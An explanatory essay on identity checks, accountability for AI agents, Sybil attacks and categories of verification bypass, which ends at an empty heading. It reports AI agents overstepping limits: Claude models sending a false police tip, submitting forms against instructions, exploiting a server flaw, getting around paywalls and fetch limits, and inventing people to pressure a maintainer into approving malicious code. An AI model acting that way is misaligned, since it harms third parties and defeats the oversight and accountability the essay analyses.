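# AI agents and identity checks: how verification is bypassed, how platforms detect it, and why accountability depends on it

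## What an identity check establishes

Online services use identity checks to find out who is asking for an account. The law requires banks to run them, and many marketplaces, payment firms and social networks run some version by choice. A common reason is accountability. If somebody misuses an account, the service wants to be able to find that person, exclude them or recover the money. AI agents complicate this because software can now fill in a sign-up form and then operate the account. How much they complicate it depends on what a given check establishes, which varies a great deal among the common checks.

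A platform is any online service that people use through accounts, from a bank to a discussion forum. An account is the record a platform keeps of a user, along with the passwords, keys or devices the user logs in with. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), an International Monetary Fund note, describes systems that interpret an objective, break it into tasks and deal with digital services with limited human input. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A traveller who tells an agent to book a hotel is a principal, and the agent may need an account on the hotel's site to make the booking.

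### Identification, verification, authentication and authorisation

Identification is the step in which a user claims an identity, for instance by typing a name and a date of birth into a form. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a claimed identity as a declaration of "unvalidated and unverified personal attributes". Identity verification establishes that the claimed identity exists and belongs to the person claiming it. Authentication happens later, each time a returning user proves control of the credentials that the platform has tied to the account. Authorisation is the decision about what that user may then do, for instance whether they may send $10,000 abroad.

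Authentication, which people often mistake for verification, shows what NIST's *Digital Identity Model* calls possession and control of an account's authenticators, meaning its passwords, devices or keys. A successful login points to a named person only if the platform verified that person at the start and the person has kept the credentials to themselves. A forum that never asked for real names can authenticate its members without knowing who they are.

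### The three steps of identity proofing

The US standard for identity checks is NIST SP 800-63-4, released in August 2025 (NIST, 2025). NIST wrote it mainly for federal agencies, and private firms may adopt it. Its volume on enrolment, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), calls the whole process identity proofing and divides it into three steps.

- Resolution: the provider collects enough information to single out one individual among the people it serves. "John Smith" will not do, but John Smith with a date of birth and a licence number usually will.
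- Validation: the provider confirms that the evidence is genuine and the details accurate, for example by inspecting a driving licence and comparing its data with the records of the department that issued it.
- Verification, in a narrower sense than the everyday one: the provider confirms that the applicant is the person to whom the evidence belongs, for example by comparing a face with the photograph on the licence.

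An application can pass one step and fail the next. Someone who presents a stolen passport should pass resolution and validation, because the passport is genuine and belongs to a real person, so only verification can stop the application. An application for an invented person should fail earlier, at validation, because no issuing authority has a matching record.

Temoshok and colleagues grade the result by identity assurance level (IAL), which measures how confident a provider can be that applicants are who they claim to be. Some accounts involve no identity proofing, and NIST accepts anonymous or pseudonymous accounts where a service doesn't need to know who the user is. For IAL1, the applicant needs one piece of evidence, which can be just a phone or bank account in their name, and the provider checks core details, including a government-issued number, against reliable records. IAL2 requires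 stronger evidence, such as a driving licence together with a phone account, or a passport whose chip carries the issuer's digital signature. IAL3 proofing takes place on site with a trained employee, who is either in the room or on a supervised video link, and the provider collects and keeps a biometric sample such as a facial image or fingerprint.

Only IAL3 always requires a physical check of the applicant. At IAL1, applicants can link themselves to the evidence by returning a code sent to a validated phone number, and at IAL2 they can do so with a code mailed to a validated postal address. Temoshok and colleagues defend mailing codes because it slows high-volume attacks, but they concede that family members and close associates could intercept the letters. Questions about personal history do not count as verification at any level.

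### Know your customer

Banks and similar firms have a legal duty to verify and monitor their customers. Both the duty and the checks are called know your customer (KYC). Under the US rule, *Customer identification program requirements for banks* in the eCFR (the government's online code of federal regulations), a bank must collect four items before it opens an account: name, date of birth for an individual, address and an identification number, which for a US person is a taxpayer number. It then verifies the customer through documents, other means such as a comparison with a credit agency's data, or both. The bank must reach a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, which is well short of certainty. It may finish verifying within a reasonable time after opening the account, so a customer can use the account while the bank is still checking. The bank must set terms for that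 period and decide in advance when it will close an account after a failed check.

*Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a proposal by US agencies in the Federal Register, would extend the same kind of duty to companies that issue payment stablecoins, which are digital tokens whose value tracks a currency.

Verification is one part of customer due diligence. The firm must also understand what the customer wants the account for, and the UK government's guidance *Using digital identities with the money laundering regulations* warns firms not to assume that a digital identity tells them this. *What is Digital Identity* (BVI FSC, 2021), the British Virgin Islands financial regulator's summary of international guidance, explains that the scrutiny continues for as long as the firm has the customer. A firm that does KYC properly therefore knows the customer's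 name and has an idea of how the account will be used. If the customer hands the account to an agent, the firm still has the right name, but the account may no longer be used as the firm expected.

### What the common checks show

Many platforms use much lighter checks than banks do. An emailed code shows that somebody can read mail at an address. Temoshok and colleagues accept it as proof that the provider can reach the applicant there, but not as verification of identity. They count a code sent to a phone number as verification only if the provider has first validated that the number belongs to the claimed person. A platform that texts a code without that validation learns only that somebody controls the number.

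A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a platform places before sign-up or another sensitive action to keep automated programs out. It tests whether a user is human, so even a perfect CAPTCHA would not identify the user. CAPTCHAs have also become less reliable at distinguishing humans from programs. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), the best agents trailed humans by about 53 percentage points. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten kinds of puzzle, and the best averaged 90% on the basic tasks. The two tests use different puzzles, so comparing their figures does not measure progress exactly. In *HLL*, the weakest agent averaged 9.4%, and scores fell when the researchers added cluttered pages or required a plausible sequence of actions leading to each answer.

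When a platform checks a payment card, it relies on KYC that was normally done by the bank behind the card. A successful charge shows that the user has the card details and that the issuer approved the payment, but the customer the bank verified may be the user's employer or parent. A bank account allows a firmer version of this check, in which the provider makes a tiny deposit and the applicant reports the amount to show access to the account.

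Of these checks, only a photographed document with a selfie ties a physical person to a legal identity. It usually includes a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera rather than a picture, mask or generated video.

| Check | What a pass shows | What the platform typically keeps | Who could supply a name later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed code | Somebody can read mail at the address | The address and the time | The email provider, if it knows its user |
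| Code by text or call | Somebody controls the number | The number and the time | The phone operator, if it registered the subscriber |
| CAPTCHA | The user solved a puzzle meant for humans | A result and technical data about the session | Nobody, from this check alone |
| Payment card | The user has card details that the issuer accepts | Part of the card number, a billing name, a transaction reference | The card issuer, from its KYC file |
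| Document with selfie | The document appears genuine and a live face matches it | Name, document details, test results, sometimes images | The platform or the contractor that ran the check |

The last column matters most when something has gone wrong. The platform can consult its own records immediately. Police, regulators and people who want to sue generally need a subpoena, a court order or some other legal power. If the platform holds only a phone number, they must repeat the process with the phone operator.

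Identity records are also kept for a limited time. A US bank keeps a customer's identifying information for five years after the account closes, but it keeps its description of the documents and its verification results for only five years after making them. The bank can therefore still have the name on an old account when it no longer has the evidence for that name. The NIST standard requires an account record that lists the type and issuer of the evidence, the methods of validation and verification, and the authenticators. After the account ends, the provider deletes the personal information on its published schedule.

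### False acceptance and false rejection

Every identity check makes two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance lets through an applicant who should have failed, so the account record names the wrong person or nobody. A false rejection turns away a genuine applicant. Setting the software to require a stricter match usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

Temoshok and colleagues set error limits for both document checks and face comparison. Software that examines documents may pass at most 10% of fraudulent documents (the false acceptance rate) and reject at most 10% of genuine ones (the false rejection rate). In one-to-one face comparison, the system may wrongly match two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons and may fail to recognise the right person at most once in 100. Performance for any demographic group may be no more than 25% worse than for the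 population as a whole.

When forgeries are rare, software can meet the document limits and still reject more honest applicants than forgers. Suppose 1,000 people apply, ten of them submit forgeries, and the software performs exactly at the limits. It accepts one forgery and rejects nine. It also rejects 99 of the 990 genuine documents, so 99 of its 108 rejections are of honest applicants. If document and face errors are independent, about 11% of genuine applicants would fail at least one of the two tests on the first attempt. Good systems may do much better than the limits, but a rejection on its own is still weak evidence of fraud. The standard recommends that providers offer rejected applicants a trusted referee, a trained employee who can decide the case on other evidence.

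### One application, from form to approval

Suppose Maria opens an account with a payments firm on her phone. The order of steps varies between firms, but a thorough remote identity check goes roughly like this.

1. Maria reads a notice that the firm will verify her identity, enters her name, date of birth, address and identification number, and accepts the terms. Software could do the typing. *Relies on a human decision: agreeing to the terms.*
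2. She solves a CAPTCHA and returns codes from her email and phone. The codes require only that whoever is filling in the form can read the messages. *Relies on a human presence, at the CAPTCHA.*
3. The firm asks for her explicit, informed consent to the use of her facial image. *Relies on a human decision.*
4. She photographs her driving licence with the phone's camera, and software looks for security features and signs of tampering. *Relies on a human body: somebody has to hold the card.*
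5. She takes a selfie, passes a liveness check, and the software compares her face with the licence photograph. *Relies on a human body.*
6. The firm compares her details with official records and with government lists of suspected terrorists. Maria does nothing here. If the records disagree, an employee may review the case. *May rely on a human decision, on the firm's side.*
7. The firm approves the application, creates the account and has Maria set up a passkey or PIN. It also writes to her validated address to say that somebody has proved her identity, with instructions for disputing it. *Relies on a human decision: if Maria never applied, she has to read the notice and object.*

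The checks on her first payment also assume that a human is approving it. UK and EU rules require strong customer authentication for electronic payments, generally two independent proofs drawn from what the payer knows, has and is. The law firm Freshfields (2026) points out that the traditional methods assume a human who enters a PIN, gives a biometric or answers a prompt on a phone. Davidovic and Tourpe, quoted in Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity*, similarly say that KYC mechanisms suit users "who explicitly approve transactions".

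Harry Varatharasan, an executive at the verification vendor ComplyCube, says in ITPro's *Your customers just gave a bot access to their wallet* that KYC works on a document and a face, and that an agent has neither. ComplyCube sells products for this problem, but the description fits steps 4 and 5. The record can still be accurate when an agent is involved. Maria could let an agent fill in the form, then hold up the licence and take the selfie herself, and the firm would have the right name on file.

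The record shows less about what happens afterwards. If Maria later gives an agent access to the account, what the firm verified about her remains true, but it does not show whether she or the agent chose a particular payment. The 2025 standard offers little help, because it applies only to natural persons and, according to NIST, does not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication or access to programming interfaces on a person's behalf. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* describes a separate concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre on the identity and authorisation of AI agents.

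## Why accountability needs a person behind the account

Maria's verified name does not show whether she or her agent made a payment, but it does tell the payments firm whom to ask. The argument that accountability depends on identity checks has five premises:

1. Accountability requires a party whom others can find, question, and either sanction or require to compensate.
2. An AI agent cannot bear sanctions itself.
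3. An account that an agent uses must therefore lead to a person or an organisation.
4. A check before access records that link while the platform can still obtain it.
5. Bans and bad reputations bind users only where a new identity costs more than they gain from misuse.

Somebody who would rather keep online services open can object to each of these, and several of the objections are partly right.

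### Somebody to answer for the harm

People want different things after someone misuses an account. A buyer whose goods never arrived wants the money back. Moderators of a forum full of spam want the spammer gone. Police who receive a false report need to question the sender. Knowing who the culprit is helps in all these cases, but compensation, at least, doesn't require it. A marketplace can take a deposit from every seller and refund cheated buyers out of it without learning any seller's name.

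A deposit can stand in for a culprit when the loss is small and money can settle it. Other cases need a person who can be held to account. In January 2014, Philadelphia police arrested a man who, they said, had phoned in a false accusation against two men over the shooting of a young woman (Associated Press, 2014). Investigators brought both men in for questioning and released them after deciding that they had nothing to do with it. The caller was charged with falsifying reports. A deposit would have done little here, because the harm to the two men was hard to price and the police needed the caller himself to find out why he had made the accusation.

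An AI agent is a poor candidate for punishment. A platform can revoke an agent's keys, a principal can shut it down, and a developer can retrain the model. These actions resemble punishment, but the loss falls on the people who wanted the agent to work. The agent owns nothing that a court could take. If a principal gives it a wallet, any fine comes out of the principal's money. Shutting an agent down doesn't have a clear target either, because the same model may be running in thousands of copies, and the principal can start another with the same instructions a minute later. A warning about penalties might well make an agent more careful, but it would do so as an instruction, so it would work equally well if there were no penalty.

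The law regularly sanctions companies, even though it cannot imprison them, because a company has money and its owners and managers lose out when it is fined. The law could in principle put agents in a similar position by granting them legal personhood, but for now they have none. In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare making agents liable on their own with treating every agent as the tool of a particular human or organisation, which answers for it. They argue that only the second approach is practicable at present, because AI lacks legal standing and the law of agency (the rules on acting for somebody else) attributes actions to principals. This conclusion favours the identity system they are promoting, which is built on the second approach, but the legal point does not depend on that system.

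Accountability requires only that some record connect the action with a person or organisation. The account is a convenient place to keep that record, but it isn't the only one.

A name on the account does not settle who is liable for an AI agent's actions. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, warns in PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* that AI companies cannot fully control their agents and that in some cases nobody else clearly controls them either. A person harmed by an agent could then find no one legally responsible. A verified account would still give that person a named party to start with, which is useful even if that party blames someone else.

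The named party may also be a front, someone who passes the check in their own name and lets another person use the account. The document is genuine and the face matches it, so the check has worked as intended, but the platform holds the name of someone who may know nothing about what the account did. Defenders of identity checks can reply that an investigator can ask the front who wanted the account and who paid for it, and that people who risk a sanction will be less willing to lend their names. This is a fair reply where fronts understand the risk and have something to lose, but it fails where they have been deceived or no court can reach them.

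### Recording the link in advance

The main reason to check people's identity before giving them access is that the platform can still refuse them something they want. Most people will show a driving licence to open a bank account, but few would come back later to show one so that the bank could sue them. Waiting also makes people harder to trace, because phone numbers pass to new subscribers, services delete old logs, and people abandon email addresses.

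Online activity leaves traces even without an identity check. A web server normally logs the network address behind each request, and an AI company that runs an agent on its own computers may also keep transcripts of the agent's instructions and steps. If such records reliably identify the source, a platform could let everyone in and investigate only the few cases that go wrong. A false murder tip sent to Philadelphia police in 2026 is a good test of this idea, because the sender passed no identity check and the source became known anyway.

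At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, the police department's site for open homicide cases. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street mentioned on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. Search Engine Journal notes that the page described no suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

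Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes a group of cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In one case, Claude sent the police a first-person account of a sighting that never happened. Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, to open accounts or log in to them, to type in personal details, or to make destructive submissions, but it had not ruled out submitting forms in general. Anthropic's reading of the transcript, which it says may change with further analysis, is that the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, but the police still received a false report.

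The Philadelphia police did not notice the false homicide tip that the model sent to their unsolved murder website. Sergeant Eric Gripp, the department's spokesman, said in a statement that the tip had gone to spam and never reached the unit that vets such information, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The department then located the submission in the site's records and called the delay "unacceptable".

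| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its own records and stops the test | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report and the police issue their statement | 83 |

The case does support the objection that logs can replace checks. Anthropic's transcript identified the source with more certainty than most identity checks could, and it also contained the model's instructions and the text it typed. The police would have known whom to call if they had a verified name, but the transcript also explained much of what had happened, which is part of accountability.

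It worked under favourable conditions, however. Anthropic had both built the model and ordered the task, so its own records identified the responsible organisation. If a customer had given Claude the task, the transcript would have led to that customer's Anthropic account, and someone would still have had to find out who was behind it. Accountability would then have depended on identity checks at Anthropic's sign-up page rather than on the police website. If whoever ordered the task had run a downloadable model on their own computer, no AI company would have had a transcript.

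Someone also has to search the records. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) attributes the delay to the order of Anthropic's review, which began in July with cybersecurity tests and reached lower-risk scenarios last. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. The first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that turned out to contain a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter picked out. The company published these figures on 9 September, nineteen days before it found the Philadelphia tip.

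The police also depended on the company's willingness to tell them. Anthropic says it notified each government agency its report concerned, but other companies may be less forthcoming. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an expert who told Reuters that he suspects leading AI companies have had further incidents that nobody has detected or disclosed, though this is hard to check.

Making the name field on the tip form compulsory would probably have achieved little, since a typed name is only a claim and agents have invented whole identities on GitHub. Requiring a verified account would have made more difference. Anthropic had told the model not to log in or create accounts, so a model that obeyed would have stopped at the login page and sent nothing, which is better than tracing a tip afterwards. But requiring verified accounts would also have defeated the purpose of the site, because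 a witness to a killing may have good reason to fear the killer. WHYY's *Philly Police creates unsolved murder website in hopes of catching killers* quotes a deputy commissioner on the value of anonymous tips, and 6abc's *Philadelphia police launch website to focus on unsolved murder cases* (2019) confirms that people could leave tips without a name from the start. The department accepts that it often won't know who is writing and relies on vetting what they write.

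Checking identity before granting access is the most dependable way to record who is responsible, provided the platform can do without people who won't identify themselves. Defenders of early checks tend to make the claim more broadly. A bank can turn such people away, but a murder tip line mostly can't, so it has to rely on vetting and whatever records others keep.

The case for early checks gets stronger as agents multiply. Lior calculates in PhillyVoice that if agents carry out a million tasks a day and make a certain mistake once in 10,000 tasks, the mistake happens about 100 times a day. An AI company can spend weeks reconstructing one false tip, but it could not do that for a hundred new cases every day. A platform with a name on file can look it up in seconds.

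### One party with many identities

Besides accounts that lead to nobody or to the wrong person, a platform can face a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many accounts that pose as independent people. John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, introduced the term in "The Sybil Attack" (2002), borrowing the name from a book about a woman with multiple personalities.

Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers cooperate without a central operator. Such a system might store a file on three computers so that no single dishonest machine can destroy it. This fails if the three computers are really one machine under three names. In Douceur's model, participants see only messages, and nothing in a message shows which machine sent it. To learn whether two identities belong to different parties, a participant must either trust a central agency that certifies them, test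 them directly, or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for them.

A direct test exploits the fact that every party has limited resources. The participant gives each identity a job that uses up computing power, storage or bandwidth, on the theory that one machine cannot do the work of many. Douceur proved four results about how far this and vouching can go:

- Suppose an attacker has ρ times the resources of the weakest participant that the system must admit. The attacker can then pass as ρ participants, rounded down to a whole number. A machine 100 times as powerful as the weakest can hold 100 identities.
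- If the tests do not all run at the same time, the number has no limit, because the attacker can use the same resources for one identity after another.
- Suppose the system admits any identity for which q accepted identities vouch. Attackers who control q accepted identities can use them to vouch for as many more as they like.
- If honest participants do not coordinate the times at which they accept identities, even an attacker with minimal resources can obtain n/q identities (rounded down), where n is the number of honest participants. With 1,000 honest participants and ten vouchers required, that makes 100 false identities.

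Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, unless participants have unrealistically equal resources and coordinate unrealistically well.

Having a central operator does not by itself exempt an online platform from this result, because the power to hand out accounts does not tell the operator which applicants are different people. A platform that relies on CAPTCHAs is testing for a resource, human attention. It tests applicants one at a time, and Douceur found no limit on how many identities one party can create under those conditions. AI agents reduce the attention needed to pass, since the best of them already solve most basic puzzles. A document check instead relies on an outside authority, the office that issued the document, which has tried to give each person only one.

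Douceur's results cover what an attacker can do, but not whether it is worth doing. If each new identity costs $5 and earns its owner $1, an attacker who can create a million of them is not much of a threat. A different paper covers the economics of identity.

### The price of a fresh start

In "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick asked what happens to reputation when anybody can drop one name and take another. In their model, a large population of players is paired at random in each round. Each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both do well if they cooperate but each does better by cheating a cooperative partner. Players can see their partner's record under the partner's current name. Some players leave after each round and new ones arrive. A player with a bad record can also return under a new name, and nobody can tell that player from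 a real newcomer.

Suppose two honest traders earn $10 each from a deal. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns $20, and the partner loses $10. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Where everyone trusts newcomers, a cheat who takes a new name after every deal earns $20 a round, twice what an honest trader earns, because the bad reputation stays with the abandoned name.

In "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms", Friedman and Resnick showed that cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established players before being trusted. Suppose a newcomer has to deal honestly in the first round and lose $10 to an established trader. A serial cheat then loses $10 under each new name before gaining $20, and so averages $5 a round. An honest trader loses the $10 once and then earns $10 in each later round. Honesty therefore earns more in the long run,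 but every honest newcomer still loses $10 because of the cheats, which is the social cost in the paper's title. Friedman and Resnick also proved that in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no stable pattern of behaviour can achieve significantly more cooperation than this one.

Many platforms restrict newcomers in some way. New sellers wait longer for their money, new forum members cannot post links, and new accounts have low spending limits. These rules annoy an honest person for a few weeks, but they are a serious obstacle for somebody who needs a new account every day.

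Friedman and Resnick also considered two alternatives. The first is an entry fee, which lets players trust newcomers from the first round because a new name costs money, but it shuts out people who would have gained only a little from taking part. The second is a pseudonym that is free but cannot be replaced. An authority confirms each person's identity and issues them one pseudonym for a given community, using cryptography that prevents even the authority from knowing which pseudonym belongs to whom. A banned person could then never return to that community under a new pseudonym, although nobody there could name them.

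This last proposal exposes a weakness in the argument for identity checks. Bans and reputations require each person to have only one identity, but they don't require anyone's legal name. A hobby forum that only wants to keep a spammer out therefore has a much weaker case for collecting passports than a bank that may have to recover stolen money. Limiting each person to one pseudonym would also restrain a principal who runs a thousand agents, as long as all the agents had to use it, but the principal could still borrow other people's pseudonyms.

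### When misuse pays

The costs of identity and the risk of a sanction fit into one inequality. Suppose somebody is considering a single act of misuse through a new account. Let *g* be the gain, *c* the cost of the identity, *p* the chance that somebody traces the act to the person who profits from it, and *S* the sanction, expressed in money. Misuse pays when

*g* > *c* + *pS*.

A banned user loses an identity that cost *c* and can buy another for the same price, so a ban does not need a separate term.

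Suppose a user can gain $20 from misuse and an identity costs $1. If tracing is impossible, *p* is zero and the user makes $19. With a 5% chance of being traced and a $1,000 sanction, the expected sanction is $50, so the user loses $31 on average. At that sanction, any chance of tracing above 1.9% makes the misuse unprofitable. Without tracing, the platform would have to raise the cost of an identity above $20 to get the same effect, and every honest applicant would bear that cost too.

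If the platform notices misuse with probability *q* and then keeps the user's deposit of *D*, the user also expects to lose *qD*. The table applies this to the same $20 gain.

| Situation (invented figures) | Cost of the identity | Expected loss later | Does misuse pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can trace the user | $1 | $0 | Yes, by $19 |
| 1% chance of tracing, $1,000 sanction | $1 | $10 | Yes, by $9 |
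| 5% chance of tracing, $1,000 sanction | $1 | $50 | No |
| No tracing, $50 deposit, platform notices half of all misuse | $1 | $25 | No |
| A front takes $5, and nobody traces the user behind the front | $6 | $0 | Yes, by $14 |

The deposit works here without anybody's name, because the platform only has to notice the misuse. But the deposit must grow with the possible gain. A platform that notices half of all thefts would have to hold almost $20,000 from each user to deter a $10,000 theft, and hardly anyone would sign up. Reputation has a similar limit. A seller with years of good reviews has something to lose even under a pseudonym, but will still gain by cheating once if the proceeds are worth more than the reviews.

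The figures for the front are based on someone willing to lend their name for $5. A front who understood the risk would want at least $50 to make up for the expected sanction, and the misuse would stop being profitable. The scheme therefore depends on people who don't know what they are agreeing to, or who have so little that a $1,000 sanction would not deter them. An identity check can confirm that such a person exists and is in front of the camera, but still leave *p* close to zero for whoever profits.

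The chance of tracing misuse to a person is the product of several chances. Suppose the platform notices half of all misuse, its records identify the right person half the time, and the authorities reach that person in one case out of five. Multiplying these gives the 5% in the example. Perfect identity records would double it to 10%, but they would not help with misuse that nobody notices, and in Philadelphia the police had not noticed the tip. A platform that spends heavily on verification and little on detecting misuse may therefore get less deterrence than it expects.

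The sanction also has to grow with the scale of the misuse. Suppose someone runs 100 accounts in the same way and gains $19 from each after paying for the identity, or $1,900 in total. A single sanction of $1,000, even if certain, would leave a profit of $900. Running 100 accounts used to take a lot of labour, which counts as part of *c*, but agents can now do much of that work.

All this describes people who consider misuse and decide whether to go ahead. The Philadelphia tip was different, because Anthropic gained nothing from it and nobody at the company chose to send it. When an agent causes harm by accident, the threat of a sanction can prevent it only by making the principal more careful. A company that expects to be penalized for its agents' mistakes has a reason to write tighter instructions, keep its tests off live websites and read its transcripts sooner. It has much less reason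 to do so if nobody can trace the mistakes to it.

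## What counts as getting past a check

Getting past an identity check makes misuse harder to trace. A bypass is a way of gaining access that a check reserves for identified people while leaving the platform's record of who is responsible false or empty. It requires three things:

1. A check applies, meaning that the platform grants this access only to people it has identified to some standard.
2. The platform has not agreed to an exception, either for this user or for agents in general.
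3. The platform's record of who is responsible ends up false or empty.

A record is false if it names somebody who doesn't exist or who has nothing to do with what the account is doing, and empty if it names nobody when the check should have produced a name. Small errors don't count as getting past a check. If Maria's agent mistypes her postcode, the payments firm can still find her. The agent's intent doesn't matter, because a surname made up to fill in a required field leaves the same useless record as one made up to deceive somebody.

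A broader definition would treat every breach of a platform's terms as a bypass. Platforms might prefer that, but they write terms for many purposes. A rule against automated browsing, for example, may protect advertising income more than the ability to find wrongdoers. The narrower definition, however, leaves out some clear deceptions, such as software ticking a box to say that it is human.

### Delegation, avoidance and intrusion

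Delegation is a principal's grant of limited authority to an agent. Authorised delegation needs the platform's permission as well as the principal's. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, a federal appeals court opinion, Smith (2026) quotes a lower court's finding of strong evidence that an AI company had entered customers' Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. If only the principal has agreed, the agent may be breaking the platform's rules, but nobody has bypassed an identity check as long as the account names the principal. Some agents may in future carry signed proof of their authority, which would let a platform see the delegation and decide whether to accept it.

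Helping someone fill in a form is less serious, because the record stays correct as long as the details are true, as in Maria's case. The agent can still make mistakes. Search Engine Journal describes an Anthropic evaluation in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. That mistake would count as a bypass only if an identity check applied and the form misstated who was applying.

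Many services have no identity check to get past. The Philadelphia tip site let anyone leave the name field blank, so the false tip was a serious fault but not a bypass. Someone who joins a forum that allows pseudonyms because a rival forum requires real names is avoiding a check, and is usually free to do so. If a service doesn't verify its customers when the law requires it to, the service is at fault. Avoiding a check counts as bypassing it only when the user gains the access that the check was meant to control.

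Software intrusion is harder to distinguish from a bypass, because an intruder also leaves no name. In another case that Search Engine Journal describes, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the software and used it to run commands on the university's server. Nobody had asked who was using the tool, and no identity record became less accurate. The university needed to repair its software, and a stricter identity check on visitors would not have fixed the flaw. An intrusion can also be a bypass, for instance when an intruder breaks in to alter the identity file.

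Some restrictions concern neither identity nor security flaws. Anthropic lists cases in which Claude reached data for which a website required a token or a fee, and others in which it got around limits in its own tool for fetching webpages. The fetch limits were Anthropic's, so bypassing them did not affect any outside platform's identity records. The fee is less clear-cut because, although charging for data is not a way of identifying people, a customer who pays by card normally gives a name. An agent that skips the payment may therefore deprive the website of that name as well as the money.

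### Five ways the record goes wrong

Bypasses fall into five broad categories, according to what the platform ends up with on file.

| Category | What the record shows | The link that breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Invented identity | A person who does not exist | The name leads to nobody |
| Stolen identity | A real person who never applied | The named person has no connection with the account |
| Human front | A real person who passed the check for someone else | The person who passed is not the one who controls the account or profits from it |
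| Reused account | The person who passed the check originally | The present user is not the person who enrolled |
| Weaker route | The original person and the original, stronger evidence | The present user never gave the proof that is on file |

An invented identity wastes an investigator's time, but a stolen one also directs suspicion at an innocent person, who may learn of the account only when a debt collector or the police get in touch. Stronger checks probably push people who want to bypass them from inventing identities towards stealing them or using fronts, since it is hard to supply official records and a live face for somebody who doesn't exist. A platform that tightens its checks may therefore have fewer false accounts, while more of the remaining ones harm a real person.

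A front may be willing, or may have been deceived into believing, for example, that the check was part of a job application. The platform's file looks the same in both cases, although only the willing front deserves blame.

Reusing an account that someone else verified exploits the gap between verification and authentication. The owner may have sold the account, lent it or lost control of it. Reuse can look a lot like delegation, but an owner who delegates, unlike one who has sold the account and forgotten about it, has set the agent a task, can withdraw permission and still answers for the result.

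A platform has a weaker route when it offers more than one way into an account and some require less proof than others. The usual example is account recovery, which every platform needs for honest customers who have lost a phone or forgotten a password. If recovery requires less proof than sign-up did, the account is only as well protected as the recovery process. The file will still show a passport and a matching face, so an investigator is likely to trust the name on the account more than they should.

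Real cases can combine these categories. A front may pass a check and sell the account to a buyer, who later loses it to someone else through account recovery. The investigator then has to trace the account through three people to find the one who misused it, and any of them may be unwilling or unable to help.

### Who decided on the bypass

An agent may bypass an identity check because a user tells it to open an account under a false name, or it may do so unprompted. For example, a researcher might ask an agent for a dataset from a website that requires registration, and the agent might register under an invented identity. The researcher asked only for the data and may never learn how the agent got it.

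When an agent bypasses a check without being told to, it often shows what Anthropic calls recklessness, "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". Anthropic found this trait in Claude when it studied a set of cybersecurity incidents. In one known case, an agent chose to use false identities during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Claude Mythos 5 created fake people to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The testers had asked only for a piece of protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs, with the cyber safeguards of its general-release models disabled.

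When a user orders an agent to bypass a check, blame starts with the user, who knew what would happen and wanted it. The developer may share the blame if the agent should have refused. If the agent chose the bypass on its own, the user's share depends on whether they could have foreseen and stopped it. More of the blame then falls on the developer who trained the agent and on whoever gave it its tools and permissions. How the law divides liability among them is a separate question.

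Many cases fall in between. A user may invite a false identity without asking for one, by telling an agent to get the account whatever it takes. Another may accept one by watching the agent enter a false name and letting it continue. The person who writes the task can also contribute without knowing it. Search Engine Journal notes that many of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 began with unclear or impossible tasks. An agent that has learned to keep trying is more likely to do something it shouldn't when it cannot finish a job honestly.

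The platform usually can't tell whether the user or the agent decided to submit a false application, because its records look the same either way. The evidence is in the instructions and the transcript, which the user or the AI company keeps. Both could gain by shifting the blame. A user who ordered the false application can say the agent thought of it, and a company whose agent acted unprompted can point to the user's instructions.

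Perplexity, the AI company in the Amazon case, argued that its shopping assistant is mere software with no intent beyond what the user directs. Amazon replied that the assistant acts autonomously under directions from Perplexity's servers, so its actions are Perplexity's. Perplexity's argument is reasonable for a purchase the customer requested, but weak for an unprompted bypass, because the user gave no direction that could supply the intent.

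### An agent with its owner's real passport

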